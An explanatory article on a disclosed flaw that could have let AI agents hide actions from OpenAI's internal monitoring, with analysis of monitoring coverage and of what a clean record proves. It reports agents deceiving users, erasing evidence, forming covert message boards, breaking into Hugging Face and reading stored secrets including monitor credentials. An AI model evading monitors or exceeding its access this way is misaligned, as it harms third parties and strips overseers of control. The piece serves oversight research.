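# The flaw that could have hidden AI agents' actions from OpenAI's internal monitoring

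## AI agents at work inside OpenAI, and who watches them

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses its own AI models for a growing part of its research. The models work as agents that write and run code, carry out experiments and help build the next generation of models. OpenAI also runs a system to monitor these agents. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR disclosed a flaw in that system, which agents could have used to hide some of their actions from it. How much such a flaw matters depends on what the agents do at OpenAI and who else would notice if something went wrong.

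### What the agents do

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code or editing files. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts agents with conventional chatbots, which write replies and leave the user to act on them. Johnston and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, studied the use of Codex, an agent that the company launched in April 2025. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and it has largely displaced ChatGPT for work there. In June 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much output with the two tools as in November 2025.

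For one researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, this means turning hunches about training data into interactive charts. He can go from a hypothesis to a working display in about an hour, according to OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026), and the patterns he finds give him ideas for new ways to train models.

That was in January. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of agent use among its researchers, describes how the work has spread since. At the start of the year, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were writing more of it, giving far more technical help, and checking that training runs, the long computations that produce a model, were going well. Agents have become good enough at fixing broken experiments that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed that help. High-level planning is still a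 tiny part of what agents produce. OpenAI calls the present stage an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

The agents' success rate varies by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for October: agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves finished models to users.

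The figure that drew most attention is the 3.1 "agent-workdays" that OpenAI's research organisation used for every workday of human labour in mid-August, up from less than one before June. It measures how long agents run, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once. The total includes time agents spend on dead ends, so Kahn's (2026) article for Fortune, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reads too much into the figure in taking it to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day.

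At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents by mid-August, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI gives its finding on growth in the title, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day by November.

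### Internal deployment

Writers on AI governance call this kind of use internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording but excludes tools still under construction, so internal deployment starts when the system is doing useful work for the company.

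Codex itself is not internal, because anyone can buy access to it. But an unreleased model that OpenAI's staff run through Codex is internal, and so, on a sensible reading, is a version with permissions that no customer gets. Kwon and Casper use the example of OpenAI's rival Anthropic connecting Claude Code, which it sells to the public, to its own private code.

Stix and colleagues expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and thought some might never be used anywhere else. OpenAI had such a case in the summer of 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two of the company's employees on it. Dean Ball referred to issues the company had observed with "the internal deployment of an unreleased model". The other, who posts as "roon", welcomed the decision to take a popular system offline for more testing even though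 this slowed the company's own work.

Kwon and Casper describe three ways in which internal deployment differs from public release.

Internal AI systems often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to those models. Their own researchers often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals interfere with research and the users are employees. The same model may also be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs, which a public chatbot can't do on the company's machines.

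People inside the company also have deeper access to the system than customers, who reach a model through an interface that limits and logs what they do. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions, which could steer an internal system towards something harmful, either on purpose or through a badly written prompt.

Companies can use internal AI systems for work they would never open to customers. The clearest example is AI research, where an agent designs experiments and writes code for the next model. Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment. The research shapes later products, and no outsider can examine it.

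Kwon and Casper infer this tendency from companies' public statements and general reasoning. OpenAI has tightened its practice since they wrote. After the company discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs training code and brought it back with significant new restrictions. In August it confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments. A company can choose to put stricter limits on an internal model than on a public one.

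### What outsiders can see

When a company releases a flawed product, the flaw tends to come out because customers complain, independent researchers run tests, journalists report the problem and competitors have reason to publicize it. Internal use doesn't bring this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper write that information flows only outward from the company, and only when the company chooses. A government cannot reliably determine which systems a developer uses internally, what they can do or whether staff follow the developer's announced safety rules. Kwon and Casper compare this with two older industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug makers must show regulators their trial protocols before they test anything. AI developers have much lighter duties, and the laws that do cover internal use have gaps.

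Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 review by 96 experts: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." More is public now, at least about OpenAI, but most of it comes from the company itself. OpenAI collected the usage figures by methods it calls preliminary, and they cover most but not all of its researchers' use of coding agents. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it would disclose troubling behaviour by its models, along with six reports of cases from the previous six months. The reports are real disclosure, but the framework is voluntary, and readers cannot tell what share of all cases the six represent, including those that nobody at OpenAI noticed.

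Misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents occasionally reaches systems outside the company. Kahn mentions evidence, which emerged in early September, that a group of the agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Outsiders could detect this because it involved someone else's system, but they would find no trace of misbehaviour that stayed within OpenAI's own network.

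The remaining option is for OpenAI to let outsiders investigate. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. The work behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) took six days. Two METR researchers went to OpenAI's premises for it, along with a Redwood Research staff member under contract to METR. Redwood is an AI safety research organisation that has worked closely with METR.

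Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about their internal use. METR is independent in its funding and conclusions, but it could not have done the study without access that only the companies could grant.

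### Why so much rests on monitoring

Misalignment is behaviour by an AI model that goes against what its developers or users intend. Misalignment monitoring means checking records of agents' actions for signs of such behaviour, so that people can step in. It is meant to catch problems in real work that tests before deployment may not reveal.

OpenAI relies on both testing and monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which testers look for bad behaviour. For internal deployment, the heading in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes both testing alignment and the instruction to "closely monitor behavior".

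Human employees monitor each other a good deal in the course of ordinary work. They read each other's code, ask how experiments are going and notice when someone is working on something that isn't theirs. Agents get less of this monitoring because they do so much work. At 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, OpenAI's researchers could not follow it all in real time even if they did nothing else. Some researchers run four or more agents at once, and the count includes subagents that other agents started.

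People still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a system or pause it. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. But this involvement is a limited safety check, because a researcher who steps in when an agent is stuck is trying to get the task done, and may never look at an agent that finishes its task and does something else on the way. Interventions also become rarer as agents complete more work unaided.

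An agent with permission to change code and start training runs may do lasting damage before anyone reads the record. Kwon and Casper argue that the usual single checkpoints, such as a review of outputs or a periodic audit, cannot capture the combined risk once AI systems can also call on one another. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) on its four-company study concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. This does not mean that any agent did so. But the assessment covered only the period up to mid-March, months before the running time of OpenAI's agents overtook the working time of its researchers.

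OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September essay, reported by Kahn, that he expects "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". He also warned that the reasoning that models write out as they work, one of the main things developers have relied on to check them, is becoming less dependable as evidence. A company that decides how fast to go based on how well it can monitor its agents needs to know when some of their activity is missing from the record. When that work stays inside the company, there is usually no customer or regulator who could point out the gap.

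## What was made public in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, METR published a post about a three-week exercise it had helped run at OpenAI that summer. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reported the main finding the same day, that AI agents could have used an exploit to stop OpenAI's system from monitoring hundreds of their recent actions. The researchers also found other vulnerabilities.

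Reuters does not define "action", but agents work in steps such as running a command or editing a file. A few hundred of these steps could make up a large part of a task.

### The exercise

The exercise was red-teaming, which means looking for a system's weaknesses as an adversary would, with the owner's consent. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters, they wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the company monitored (they put the share eligible for monitoring at about 75% to 94% for its more powerful models) and to learn whether agents could, in principle, disable or get around the monitoring system. Whether agents could evade monitoring is a separate question from how often they actually try, which is much harder to settle in three weeks.

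According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), a blog post about the exercise, the two researchers saw OpenAI's internal codebase, its internal documentation, and the monitor's configuration details and prompts (the written instructions that tell an AI model what to look for). They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers from the monitoring, safety-systems and security teams.

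METR calls this "deep access". An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with this kind of access to some of its internal systems. This has an advantage over testing a finished model from outside, because an evaluator who can only question a model learns nothing about the system that monitors it. The arrangement was new enough that METR described the exercise as a pilot.

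Someone accompanied the outside researchers at all times on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which they could not take out of the offices, according to *外部评估人员发现OpenAI内部监控系统漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 that draws on Reuters. The article also says that AI companies, outside experts and the US government have all called for independent evaluation, but the companies worry that evaluators who have been inside will leak proprietary information to competitors. OpenAI's restrictions are a reasonable response to that worry. They also gave OpenAI control over the researchers' equipment and movements, which left the evaluation some way short of fully independent, though the researchers still found flaws.

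The researchers described their results in a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and the public received a summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and to letting OpenAI remove sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, the outside group could disclose details about what the company had cut, but IT之家 reports that METR and Redwood did not have that right this time. Both hope future evaluations will be more transparent.

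If the summary leaves out part of the monitoring system, readers therefore cannot tell whether the researchers never looked at that part, looked and found nothing, or found something that OpenAI removed. Bot Mutiny notes that METR presented the exercise as a trial of deep access, not as an attempt to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

The findings describe the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, the day the exercise began and three months before the exploit was made public. OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise, and METR says the exercise did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage". The exercise is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI watched its agents in the first part of the summer, but much weaker evidence of how it watched them in the autumn.

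The pilot's small scale, with two people working for three weeks, is no reason to doubt the exploit, since they only had to find the flaw once. But a longer or larger exercise might have found more flaws, so the list of findings may be incomplete.

### Vulnerability, exploit and incident

Press reports use computer security terms loosely. Reuters counts the exploit as one of "several new vulnerabilities", and IT之家 calls it a vulnerability. The difference between "exploit" and "vulnerability" matters because the terms describe problems of very different seriousness.

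A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that could be used against the system's purpose. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability, even if no one has used it. An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised behaviour occurred.

Suppose a pharmacist asks an inspector to check the building, and the inspector finds a faulty lock on the storeroom. The faulty lock is a vulnerability. If the inspector then works out how to open the locked door without a key, that method is an exploit. There has still been no incident, because the pharmacist asked for the check and nobody has come in without permission. If a stranger had walked in through the same door a month earlier, that would have been an incident, even if he had taken nothing.

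The pharmacist can't tell from the inspector's discovery whether a stranger ever got past the faulty lock. To find out, the pharmacist would want to know how long the lock had been faulty, and would then count the stock and check any camera recordings from that period.

METR disclosed an exploit, which is more serious than a weakness that might prove unusable in practice but less serious than an incident. Reuters writes that agents "could have" used it and does not report that any did. Any use by an agent would have been an incident, whatever actions it hid, because OpenAI's agents are not permitted to hide their work from the company's monitors.

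To exploit the flaw, an agent would have had to discover it and have some reason to conceal what it was doing. The two researchers were looking for weaknesses, and they could read the monitor's instructions and interview its engineers. An agent doing an ordinary research task had not been assigned to look for weaknesses and presumably could not interview the engineers. Actual use is therefore less likely than the existence of an exploit might suggest.

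It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this. The agents work on OpenAI's own code, so they have some familiarity with the company's systems, and METR's four-company study had already raised the possibility of a small rogue deployment. Something that one agent is very unlikely to find by chance also becomes less unlikely to be found when many agents are running all day.

An exploit against monitoring interferes with the systems OpenAI would normally use to notice a problem, so the flaw is more like a fault in a security camera than a fault in a lock. The absence of any reported incident is some evidence that the flaw was not exploited, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary break-in, where someone could notice that goods were missing.

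Reuters does not connect the exploit with the actual compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure discovered that July. The close dates alone do not establish a connection.

OpenAI's September reporting framework is for "tracking, investigating, and disclosing instances of model misalignment". An exploit that no agent is known to have used seems to fall outside it, because the exploit is a weakness in the company's defences and not something a model did. The public learned of this one because OpenAI let outsiders look for it and then publish a summary.

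### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told METR that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR said it had not evaluated this claim.

OpenAI's statement covers only the flaws that affected production safeguards, which are the protections on systems in actual use rather than systems still being built or tested. It leaves open whether the researchers found other flaws and, if so, what became of them. The exploit could have hidden the actions of working agents, so it is very probably among the flaws that OpenAI says it has patched, but the statement as Reuters reports it does not address each flaw individually.

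In the remarks that reached the press, OpenAI did not dispute the findings. According to IT之家, the company said the results had helped it strengthen its safeguards while it expanded the monitoring system, and would inform future work with METR and other outside evaluators. By announcing a patch, OpenAI in effect accepted that the flaws existed, so the two sides appear to agree on that point. It remains uncertain what happened before the patch and how well the patch works.

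### What the public account leaves open

The flaw could have hidden AI agents' actions from OpenAI's internal monitoring. How long had it been there, and has anyone searched the past records for signs that an agent used it?

The public account establishes only that the flaw was present at some point on or before 21 July, not when it was introduced. It could have arrived with a change made a few days earlier, or been there for as long as OpenAI had been monitoring its agents. The date of the patch is also missing from the press reports, so neither the start nor the end of the exposure is known. The length of that period matters more than usual because the agents' workload was growing so quickly. A month of exposure in July would have covered far more agent activity than a month in the winter.

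The answer to the second question depends partly on whether OpenAI has records of the actions that escaped monitoring. If it does, it could examine what its monitors missed. If not, it would have to look for indirect traces, such as changes to code or files that no monitored action accounts for. Signs that the flaw had been used would make the finding an incident rather than just an exploit. The October press reports do not mention any such search by OpenAI.

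On 29 October, a week after METR's post, OpenAI published a longer account of the monitoring system, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It describes several layers of automated checks, from probes of a model's internal activity to an AI reviewer and then an investigating agent, with human responders behind them. It also covers what the monitors have found in internal traffic and how OpenAI evaluates the system through red-teaming, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic.

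Audits of current traffic can help show how well the system works now, but determining whether an agent used the exploit in July or earlier would require searching the older records. It remains unconfirmed whether OpenAI has publicly answered either question, in that post or elsewhere.

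## How much was monitored, and what a clean record shows

Nobody has reported that an agent used the exploit. How strongly this suggests that no agent did depends on how much of the agents' activity the monitoring system covered, how well the monitors detected problems, and whether an agent could affect what the monitors received.

### Four meanings of "monitored"

A company that says it monitors its agents could mean several things. Suppose an agent comes across a password in a shared folder and copies it to use later.

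If the monitoring system does not collect records from where the agent was working, the copying was never eligible for monitoring. If the system did collect the record but the monitor was not working that afternoon, the copying was eligible but not examined. A monitor might also have examined the record, classified it as routine work and raised no flag. Or it might have raised a flag that stayed in a queue and that no one reviewed. In all four cases, the password is missing from the company's list of confirmed problems.

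Each stage can pass on only what it received from the stage before, so the amount shrinks along the way. "We monitor 90% of our agents' work" could mean that people have read 90% of the records, which would be astonishing, or that 90% of the records go to a place where a monitor could examine them, which is a much more modest claim.

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitoring system is set up to examine. It is an upper limit on how much the monitors examined, and it doesn't measure how often they were right. Because OpenAI automates most of the later stages, people there very probably read only a small fraction of the covered activity.

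### The estimate of 75% to 94%

The outside researchers estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, one of the company's 2026 models, was eligible for monitoring, Reuters reports. About 6% to 25% of that traffic was therefore not eligible.

At the pessimistic end of the range, more than four times as much traffic goes unmonitored as at the optimistic end. Reuters does not say whether the range reflects uncertainty about a single figure or coverage that varied between models or from week to week. The estimate also excludes traffic from models weaker than GPT-5.5, so it does not describe all of OpenAI's agents. That exclusion is sensible if the stronger models are the main worry.

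Having 75% of traffic eligible for monitoring is plenty for learning how often agents do something common, but much less adequate for ruling out a single serious act. If agents cut a corner in one of every thousand units of traffic, evenly spread, then 750,000 eligible units contain about 750 examples, far more than anyone needs to see the pattern. But a single act that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the traffic has a one in four chance of falling where no monitor could examine it.

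Even that one-in-four figure depends on treating a share of traffic as a share of something else, such as tasks. Reuters does not define a unit of traffic, but under any likely definition a long task produces far more of it than a short one. In an invented example, agents carry out 10,000 tasks of 100 units each, and 15% of the traffic, or 150,000 units, is ineligible for monitoring. Those units could be 1,500 whole tasks that no monitor can examine, while the other 8,500 are complete. They could also be 15 units from every task, in which case the monitors would have most of each task but might lack the one step needed to make sense of the rest. If task lengths vary, the same 15% could be a few very long tasks or many thousands of short ones.

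Gaps within a task matter more when a company tries to judge an agent's work as a whole, because this requires an unbroken record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode in the summer when the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, saw new kinds of failure, and paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added "trajectory-level monitoring", which looks at the whole course of an agent's actions.

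The share of traffic monitored also doesn't measure the share of risk covered. An agent that summarises documents and can't change anything may produce a lot of traffic and almost no danger, while an agent allowed to alter the code that trains new models could do lasting harm in a few steps. OpenAI notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so risk may well rise with the length of a task, not only with total traffic.

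The published figure of 85% of traffic monitored doesn't show how much of the risk was covered. A company that knows where its gaps are would sensibly cover its riskiest agents first, so the monitored traffic might carry, say, 99% of the risk. But the share could also be below 85% if monitoring tends to come last to new tools and unusual set-ups, where agents may have wide permissions and little track record.

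### The argument from a clean record

OpenAI's record is not clean. The six reports it published in September include cases of models acting without authorisation or evading oversight, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). The company had already written separately about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People are likely to argue that if monitoring found nothing serious, nothing serious happened, but OpenAI could not make that argument about its agents in general.

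But the argument keeps its appeal for any particular worry. Someone who wonders whether an agent hid a serious act from the monitors in June will notice that no such act has come to light, and may stop there. Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. If an agent had done something serious, the act would have been in traffic that was eligible for monitoring.
2. A monitor would have examined the act and flagged it.
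3. A person would have reviewed the flag and understood how serious the act was.
4. The agent's own conduct would not have affected whether its act came into view.

The premises about eligibility, flagging and review are unlikely to hold without exception. But if each holds most of the time, the conclusion becomes "probably nothing serious happened", which is still worth knowing. The coverage estimate helps quantify eligibility, with the reservations above.

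In its study of four companies, METR found that real monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR also thought that monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models of the time had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks.

A monitor's catch rate can change with the agent it monitors, however. In experiments that METR (2026) summarised in February, AI agents attempted one of METR's standard test tasks and were also supposed to carry out a side task. A second model reviewed their actions to detect whether they were pursuing something besides the standard task. Its accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company that measures a catch rate of 80% in March and switches to a stronger agent in June therefore can't assume that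 the rate is still 80%.

Without the premise about the agent's own conduct, the argument can fail completely even if coverage is high. For comparison, suppose a laboratory that tests athletes for doping loses 15% of its samples by accident. A season without positive tests is still decent evidence of a clean sport, since most athletes who doped would have had their samples tested. Now suppose that athletes can make their own samples disappear, and that those who doped do so. A season without positive tests is then worthless as evidence. The laboratory may again lose 15% of its samples, so the loss rate alone does not distinguish the two cases.

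Monitoring gaps can coincide with misbehavior even when nobody is hiding anything. If monitoring failed more often on very long tasks, and agents also misbehaved more often on them, the record would understate how often agents misbehaved. More seriously, an agent could use an exploit to create a gap when it had something to hide. METR disclosed a flaw of this kind. It is a separate problem from the 6% to 25% of traffic that was ineligible, and raising coverage would not necessarily have fixed it.

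### A worked example

A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Its numbers are invented, except for the low and high ends of the coverage estimate, and none is an estimate of the actual risk at OpenAI.

Suppose someone who hasn't seen the monitoring results puts the chance that an agent did something serious in a given month at 10%. Coverage is 85%, and monitoring catches 80% of the serious acts it covers, meaning that a monitor flags the act and a person recognises it for what it is. For simplicity, assume that a month contains at most one serious act and that a month without one always produces a clean record.

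In 1,000 such months, an agent would do something serious in 100. The act would fall within coverage in 85 of those months, and monitoring would catch it in 68. That leaves 32 months in which something serious happened but the record is clean. The 900 months in which nothing serious happened also have clean records. Something serious therefore happened in 32 of the 932 months with clean records, so a clean record lowers the chance that something serious happened from 10% to about 3.4%.

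The same reasoning works for other numbers. If p is the chance beforehand, c the coverage and d the share of covered acts that monitoring catches, then the chance of serious misbehaviour after a clean record is

p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)].

The result is about 4.3% with 75% coverage and about 2.7% with 94% coverage. The calculation treats the share of traffic monitored as the probability that a serious act is monitored, which is correct only if serious acts are spread evenly through the traffic.

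Now suppose that an agent that misbehaves always keeps its actions out of view. All 100 of the bad months then produce clean records, as do the 900 good ones. Something serious happened in 100 of these 1,000 clean months, so the chance is still 10%. Checking the monitoring results doesn't change the estimate, and it wouldn't even if official coverage were 100% and the monitors never missed anything they were shown.

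| Can a misbehaving agent keep its actions out of view? | Coverage | Chance of serious misbehaviour after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| No | 75% | 4.3% |
| No | 85% | 3.4% |
| No | 94% | 2.7% |
| No | 100% | 2.2% |
| In half of cases | 85% | 6.8% |
| Always | Any | 10% |

In this example, moving from one end of the coverage estimate to the other changes the result by about 1.6 percentage points. Whether agents can hide changes it by up to 6.6 points at 85% coverage. Coverage is easier to report and improve, but on these numbers it matters less than whether agents can hide.

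It is extreme to assume that a misbehaving agent could always stay out of view. The exploit that Reuters describes applied to hundreds of recent actions, which may not be everything an agent had done, and an agent might have attracted attention while looking for the exploit. METR reported in June that agents were markedly weaker at tasks that call for stealth or for anticipating an adversary than at ordinary engineering. It also judged, based on a separate exercise at Anthropic, that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, partly because monitors that could read the models' planning would catch the attempt early. If a misbehaving agent could stay out of view in half of cases, the chance after a clean record would be 6.8%, and even half looks high given METR's evidence from the spring. That evidence gets weaker as models improve, and also as their written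 reasoning becomes a less dependable guide, which OpenAI's chief scientist has warned is happening.

The example is also too pessimistic in assuming that monitoring has only one chance to catch an agent. An agent that misbehaves may well do so repeatedly. If it commits five serious acts in a month, and monitoring has an independent 68% chance of catching each one, monitoring will almost certainly catch at least one. A clean record then lowers the chance of serious misbehaviour from 10% to about 0.04%.

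This works only if the five chances are independent. Suppose the 15% of activity outside coverage consists of whole tasks, and all five acts belong to the same task. If that task is outside coverage, monitoring misses every act, however many there are. The chance after a clean record is then about 1.6%, roughly forty times higher, with the same coverage and the same monitors. A description of where the gaps are would therefore be more useful for judging a clean record than a more precise percentage.

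### Ability and inclination

An obvious objection is that an agent that could have hidden its actions may not have wanted to. METR and Redwood's findings are evidence about ability. The table row marked "always" is alarming only to someone who already thinks that agents might do something serious.

The objection is right about that, and it changes the starting estimate in the calculation. Someone who thinks agents have little inclination to misbehave might start at 1% instead of 10%. After a clean record, the chance is about 0.3% if agents can't hide their actions and 1% if they always can. Both are low, but in the second case the monitoring has contributed nothing. All the reassurance comes from the initial belief about agents' inclination, which needs its own evidence.

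METR separates these matters into means, motive and opportunity, terms borrowed from detective work. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether their attempts could succeed given the safeguards. Coverage and the exploit both belong under opportunity. The objection is that opportunity is harmless without motive, so METR's findings on motive matter too.

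Its *Frontier Risk Report* applied the scheme to agents used inside four companies, including OpenAI, between 16 February and 16 March 2026. On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement.

The evidence on motive is mixed. METR collected incidents from developers' published and private reports and from cheating in its own tests. It rated them by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and what it had done to avoid detection. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Some of these actions were egregious, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain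 long-term power.

The agents METR studied did not show the sort of ambition people usually associate with AI systems escaping control, but they were willing to conceal what they had done. METR's examples include lying to users, discouraging people from investigating a falsehood and erasing evidence. Even an agent with no long-term plan could benefit from a gap in monitoring if it had broken a rule to get a difficult job done.

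METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments of agents running on their own. They lacked the means to make one highly robust. They could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

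METR's reassurance about large rogue deployments depends on an active investigation, which limits what a clean record can show. A company investigates when it has a reason to, and an alert from the monitors is one of the most likely reasons. The reassurance is therefore weakest at a company whose monitors have raised no alarm and whose staff see no need to look further.

METR acknowledges several weaknesses in its study. Companies could drop out silently until they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and left. Participants could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR depends on good relations with these companies and set a fairly high bar for challenging what they removed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could neither defend solidly nor connect closely to its main assessment. But the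 companies had no right to approve the report, and METR states that they removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. The pressures on METR all favoured the companies, so they are a poor reason to think it exaggerated the risk.

A bigger limitation here is that METR's conclusion is general and does not assess OpenAI's agents in particular. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The conclusion also covers models that were at least four months old when the exercise at OpenAI began, and companies had newer ones by then. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

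Some of the evidence about motive has the same weakness as the argument it is supposed to support. METR knew of no agent making a serious bid for power, but this clean record also depends partly on what companies' monitors had noticed. METR also considered what behavior training rewards, what companies' own red-teaming had found, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it. Those sources don't depend on the monitors, but they are less direct because they concern what agents might be inclined to do rather than what they did at work.

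In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on various alignment tests, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has improved the models or only taught them to do well on the tests. Someone who wants to begin the calculation at 1%, on the grounds that today's models are well behaved, would first have to show that training has done more than raise their test scores.

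OpenAI wrote in December that monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial audits can each reveal some things about alignment but fall short on others. The failures that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model in the summer show what monitoring can add, because the tests before deployment had missed them and they appeared only when staff used the model.

An agent's monitored behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave unmonitored. It may behave well because it has no inclination to misbehave, or because its work hasn't yet given it a reason to, and the monitors would record the same thing in both cases. Auditors can create such a reason and see what the agent does, though a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would at work. Companies can also test the monitors by running known examples of misbehaviour through them and counting how many they catch. This would replace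 the invented 80% in the calculation with a measured figure, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour included in the test.

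## The Hugging Face breach and the need to act on warnings

OpenAI can test its monitors on at least one serious real example. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier, and an alert had reached the company's responders two weeks before the break-in.

### The warnings and the decisions

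The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work separately, in an isolated environment without internet access.

The trouble began earlier, during training. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team noticed some of this access and an agent using the board.

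On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In the Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

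The agents overloaded the shared service, causing it to fail on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

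A day later, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of the servers that run its live service. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found in its investigation that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's published timeline contains no alert from those three days.

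### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI's discovery began on 19 July, when its security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the technical report treats as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. The report's entry for 14:43 records that agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. (Sabin writes that the agents breached OpenAI's systems "at the same time" as Hugging Face's, but the secrets were lost six days after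 the attack on Hugging Face ended.)

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July, the day researchers from METR and Redwood started their exercise on the monitoring system. Because of this timing, the system was changing while they examined it.

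OpenAI therefore discovered the breach through a different intrusion by its agents. If the agents had not also intruded into OpenAI's own systems, Hugging Face might well have linked the breach to OpenAI first, because its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI system.

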